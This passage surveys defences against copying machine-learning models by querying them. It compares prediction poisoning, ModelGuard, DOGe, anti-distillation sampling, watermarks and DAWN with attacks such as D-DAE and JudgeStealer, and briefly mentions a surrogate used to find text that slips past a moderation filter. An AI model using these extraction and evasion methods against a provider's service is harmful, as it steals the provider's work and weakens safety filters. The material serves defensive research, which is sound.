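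*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested poisoned probabilities as a defence for an image classifier with 256 object categories. The copier had the victim's answers to 50,000 public photographs and used the same type of network as the victim. Without a defence, the copy labelled 83.0% of test images correctly. When the copier trained on poisoned probabilities without noticing the poisoning, accuracy fell to 66.2%. When the copier discarded the probabilities and trained only on the labels, accuracy rose to 72.5%.

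A copier can do better by learning to reverse the perturbation. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, developed an attack that works in three steps, as Tang and colleagues describe it:

1. The copier trains small classifiers of its own and applies the defence to their answers, which gives it both the clean and the altered version of each answer.
2. It trains a network to turn altered answers back into clean ones.
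3. It runs the victim's answers through this network and trains the copy on the result.

This raised the copy's accuracy against prediction poisoning to 80.2%. The method can also identify which defence a provider is using, so the copier needn't know in advance. In a later paper, *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses*, some of the same researchers again tried to break defences that alter a model's answers.

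Tang and colleagues added a stronger attack. It applies the defence to many possible clean answers, records the results in a table, and estimates each original answer by averaging the clean answers that the defence turns into the altered one. The copy reached 82.8% accuracy, which almost completely cancelled the defence. To keep the table small, the researchers filled it with answers close to the true ones, but a real copier wouldn't know the true answers. The result is therefore a worst case for the defence, though D-DAE had recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the true answers this way.

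Adaptive misinformation, another defence for image classifiers, returns wrong answers only for inputs unlike the victim's training data. This spares customers who send ordinary images, but the strongest attack defeated it just as thoroughly. The defence can also make the victim less accurate. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which tested a label-only attack against it, reports that the strictest setting lowered the victim's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%. The defence would suit a moderation service especially poorly, because customers rely on the service to judge unusual and disguised text.

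### What ModelGuard can guarantee

Tang and colleagues' defence is designed to limit what a copier could recover by any method. It keeps the most likely category unchanged and caps the total change to the probabilities. Within those limits, it groups similar answers and returns one answer for each group.

For each category, the provider keeps an ordered list of past answers. When a new answer comes up, the provider returns the first entry within the permitted distance of it. If no entry is close enough, the provider adds the new answer to the end of the list and returns it unchanged. Because the provider always takes the first match, the same image gets the same answer even after the list has grown.

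When the researchers instead returned the nearest entry, sending the same 50,000 images twice produced a different answer for 2,335 of them. Averaging each pair of answers reduced the copier's mean error on those images from 0.300 to 0.193.

The guarantee depends on how uncertain the copier remains about the clean answer after seeing the altered one. For a single score, the bound becomes

mean squared error of the copier's best guess ≥ exp(2h) / (2πe),

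where h is the remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy. If the answer reveals only that the true score lies somewhere in a band one point wide, with every value equally likely, h is zero and the bound is 0.059. The best guess is the middle of the band, which has a mean squared error of 0.083. Doubling the width of the band quadruples both numbers.

The bound is weaker when the copier can use other answers to narrow the band. In the linear example, the scores of different texts all depend on the same 4,096 weights, so the uncertainty about any one score falls as the copier collects more of them. ModelGuard can limit what one answer reveals, but if the victim model is simple enough, no rule of this kind can stop the copier from combining answers to estimate each score more precisely.

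Tang and colleagues compared the defences on four classifiers. The table gives the highest agreement between copy and victim that any of their attacks achieved.

| Defence | 256 categories | 200 categories | 100 categories | 10 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 79.7% | 72.1% | 89.7% |
| Rounding probabilities to one decimal place | 86.2% | 72.5% | 70.7% | 89.5% |
| Prediction poisoning | 87.8% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 89.7% |
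| Adaptive misinformation | 87.9% | 79.7% | 71.8% | 89.6% |
| ModelGuard | 79.1% | 59.3% | 64.2% | 87.1% |
| Label only | 78.4% | 57.6% | 65.7% | 88.1% |

ModelGuard and bare labels were the only defences that still helped much against the best attack. With ModelGuard, but not with bare labels, customers still get some idea of the classifier's confidence, which they can use to spot images unlike anything it was trained on. At moderate settings ModelGuard preserved most of this ability, and it added very little to the response time.

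Neither defence helped much with ten categories. Tang and colleagues explain that a copier can learn such a classifier from its labels alone, and a defence that keeps the label correct can't prevent this. Many moderation classifiers return only a yes or no for each kind of harm, so they resemble the last column more than the others.

Apparently no one has tested prediction poisoning, ModelGuard or D-DAE on a reward model or judge, and it isn't obvious how the defences would work on one. A provider that returns 256 probabilities can mislead the copy in many directions, but a provider that returns one score can only move it up or down. To push the copy the wrong way, the provider would have to move the score past the copy's current guess, which the provider doesn't know. Grouping nearby scores, as ModelGuard does with probabilities, would amount to rounding with uneven steps. Tang and colleagues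 say their method can extend to other tasks with different limits, but they tested it only on image classification.

Sun and colleagues suggest applying ModelGuard to the log-probabilities or other numbers that a language model returns with its text, while leaving the text unchanged. This would not affect customers who read only the verdict, but it also would not stop JudgeStealer, which uses only the verdict.

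### Defences for generated text

A provider can alter a chatbot's reply far more freely than a score. A long reply contains hundreds of word choices that make little difference to the reader, and the provider can choose the wording that is least useful for training a copy.

DOGe, a 2025 defence by Li, Tan and colleagues, retrains the victim's last layer, which turns its internal representation into words. Sun and colleagues describe two training goals, which are to keep the victim's replies useful and to push its word probabilities as far as possible from those of a stand-in for the copier's model, in the hope that this will hinder real copies too.

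They built a version of this defence and used JudgeStealer to copy a judge with and without it:

| Measure of agreement with the victim | Qwen3-1.7B, no defence | Qwen3-1.7B, defence | Llama-3.2-1B, no defence | Llama-3.2-1B, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 49.9% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Within one point | 73.7% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Same winner of a pair | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
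| Same ranking | 53.8% | 53.1% | 42.6% | 41.1% |

The largest fall was 1.5 percentage points, in the Llama surrogate's rankings. The average error in predicted scores rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 points.

The judge's output format explains much of this. Sun and colleagues told the judge to reply only with "Score:" and a number in brackets. Only the number varies, so the defence has one meaningful token to change. Changing a 7 to a 6 might mislead the copier, but it would mislead the customer equally. Smaller changes to the probabilities usually have no visible effect, because the copier sees only the final number. If the defence lowered the probability of a 7 from 90% to 80%, only about one answer in ten would change.

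This version of the defence failed to protect scores in the test, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether the same altered judge would have spoiled the training of a model that copied its longer replies. If the judge explained its verdicts, the defence would have more text to alter. Explanations made JudgeStealer's copies better, so spoiling them might remove that benefit, but a copier could still discard the explanations and train on the scores.

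*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* proposes a defence against copiers who use many accounts. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and the provider controls the random numbers. The defence sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many prompts from each group an account has sent. The group and the count determine the random numbers for the reply.

A customer with one account sees no difference, because each new prompt in a group gets new random numbers. But if two accounts each send their first algebra question, both replies use the same random numbers and will tend to resemble each other. Someone copying the model with 50 accounts therefore gets much less variety than 50 accounts normally would. In the simplest version, the proven limit on the gap between a copy's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks as the number of queries per account grows,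 rather than as the total grows. With 50 accounts, that limit is about seven times as large.

The researchers tested the method by training small models on replies from a large Qwen model. They made ten versions of each prompt and let prompts in the same group share random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping.

| Test and model | Before training | Trained on ordinary replies | Trained on protected replies |
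|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed between 19% and 44% of the improvement, but every distilled model still gained from the protected replies. In a separate experiment with image generators, the defence had little effect until the sharing of random numbers was nearly complete.

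A copier could try to work out the groups and then send similar prompts from the same account, or reword them so they fall into different groups. The researchers raise both possibilities but tested only errors in the grouping, not deliberate evasion. They also point out that academics who run large evaluations from several accounts would get less varied replies, and recommend that providers give them a separate way to get access.

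The method does little to protect scoring models. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the method has no random choice to control. A judge's verdict may vary a little, but a copier wants the judge's usual verdict on many texts rather than varied verdicts on one. A copier also doesn't need several accounts to make a rough copy.

### Watermarks in a judge's words

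A watermark is a hidden pattern in the original model's answers that may carry over into a copy, where the provider can look for it later. It doesn't prevent copying, but finding it could support a complaint or a lawsuit, and that risk might deter a company that plans to sell its copy.

The watermark that Sun and colleagues tested divides the vocabulary into "green" words and others, with a division that depends on the preceding text. The victim slightly favours green words. To test a suspected copy, the provider has it write some text, counts the green words, and calculates

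z = (green words − expected green words) / standard deviation expected by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green, 100 words of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 5. Finding 70 gives z = 4, the usual threshold for detection. About one in 32,000 unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance.

| Model | z |
|---|---|
| Watermarked victim, Qwen3-32B | 6.92 |
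| Qwen3-1.7B copy of the watermarked victim | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B copy of the watermarked victim | −0.26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B copy without a watermark | −1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B copy without a watermark | −1.11 |

The watermark was easy to detect in the victim model but undetectable in the copies. The copies' values were about 0.8 higher than those of copies made without a watermark, which is far too small a difference to accuse anyone of extraction.

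The victim model probably output more than bare scores when the researchers measured its watermark, because a single response would need about 48 words to reach z = 6.9, even if half the vocabulary and every word in the response were green. A copy trained on scores learns hardly any of the victim's wording, so it can inherit almost none of the watermark.

Longer text carries watermarks better. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites work by Sander and colleagues in which models kept detectable traces of a watermark even when only a small part of their training data carried it. According to *Yes, My LoRD*, copied models that learn to repeat the victim model's text can accidentally pick up its watermark. LoRD's training method is designed to avoid this.

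### Deliberately wrong answers

A provider can also put the watermark in the scores or labels. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) proposed giving deliberately wrong answers to a small, secret selection of queries. A copy trained on those answers should repeat the mistakes, and an independently developed model should not.

To decide which inputs get a wrong answer, the provider combines each input with a secret key and calculates a number that looks random to anyone without the key. If the number falls in the lowest 0.5% of its range, for example, the provider returns a wrong answer, and another part of the number determines which one. The provider can repeat the calculation later to identify the answers it changed. Every client who sends the same input gets the same answer, so copiers can't find the changed answers by comparing accounts. Because clients send different inputs,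 the provider can use the particular mistakes in a copy to identify whose queries trained it.

*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reproduces results in which copies of small image classifiers repeated between 92% and 99% of the deliberately wrong answers that served as watermarks. Szyller and colleagues report that DAWN could prove ownership with a chance of error below one in 2^64, while reducing the victim model's accuracy by 0.03% to 0.5%.

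A provider can confidently identify a copied model only if the copier collected enough marks, which are deliberately wrong answers. Suppose an unrelated yes/no moderation classifier agrees with the victim on 90% of texts. It would match each mark about 10% of the time, because it disagrees with the victim's real verdict that often. If these matches were independent, the provider would need 20 marks to bring the chance of a false accusation below one in 2^64. If 0.5% of answers were marked, a copier would have to send about 4,000 queries to collect 20. A copier who sent only 600 queries would collect about three, and an unrelated classifier would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all three.

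Honest customers get deliberately wrong answers at the same rate as copiers. At a rate of 0.5%, a customer who used OpenAI's free moderation allowance of 5,000 requests a day would get 25 of them. Each would either block a harmless message or let a harmful one through, and the customer couldn't tell which answers were wrong. Such errors may be tolerable in sorting photographs, but a provider would struggle to defend them after a threat or an image of abuse got past the filter.

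DAWN also assumes that copiers have no expectation of what the right answer should be. But anyone copying a judge can compare its scores with those of a free public model, notice a score of 2 for a clearly good answer, and delete that example before training. A change from 7 to 6 would be harder to notice, but it would be weaker evidence of copying, since a judge trained independently might well give a 6. DAWN chooses wrong answers by shuffling the probabilities of the most likely categories, so it would need a new rule for a reward model that returns one number.

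A provider could instead shift every score by a secret amount too small for customers to notice. These shifts resemble the fixed noise described earlier, so a copy that generalises well would average most of them away, and a copier could remove more by rounding the scores.

Checking for any watermark also requires access to the suspected copy. Szyller and colleagues designed DAWN for copies offered through an API and explicitly excluded copies kept private. An attacker who uses a surrogate to search for text that evades a filter has no reason to let anyone else query the surrogate. A developer who trains a chatbot on a surrogate's scores may release only the chatbot, which wouldn't show the marked scores.

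### Costs and tests of each defence

The last column covers copiers who know about the defence and try to get around it. Results on images may not apply to scoring models.

| Defence | Cost to honest users | Tested on a scoring model? | Tested against an adaptive copier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | less reliable individual scores | apparently not | in theory only: averaging removes it |
| Rounding | fewer distinctions between similar texts | indirectly: judges that return whole numbers are still copyable | yes, on images: little protection |
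| Label only | no measure of confidence | yes, on text classifiers: small loss of agreement | yes, on images: helps with many categories |
| Prediction poisoning | distorted probabilities | apparently not | yes, on images: almost no protection |
| Adaptive misinformation | wrong answers on unusual inputs | apparently not | yes, on images: almost no protection |
| ModelGuard | less precise probabilities | apparently not | yes, on images: helps with many categories |
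| DOGe-style retraining | possible loss of quality in longer text | yes: accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points | no: JudgeStealer made no special adjustment |
| Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling | less variety for people with several accounts | apparently not | no |
| Watermarked text | slightly altered wording | yes: copies showed no detectable mark | not on judges; LoRD aims to resist it on other text |
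| Deliberately wrong answers (DAWN) | up to 0.5% of accuracy | apparently not | yes, on images: marks survived attempts to evade them |
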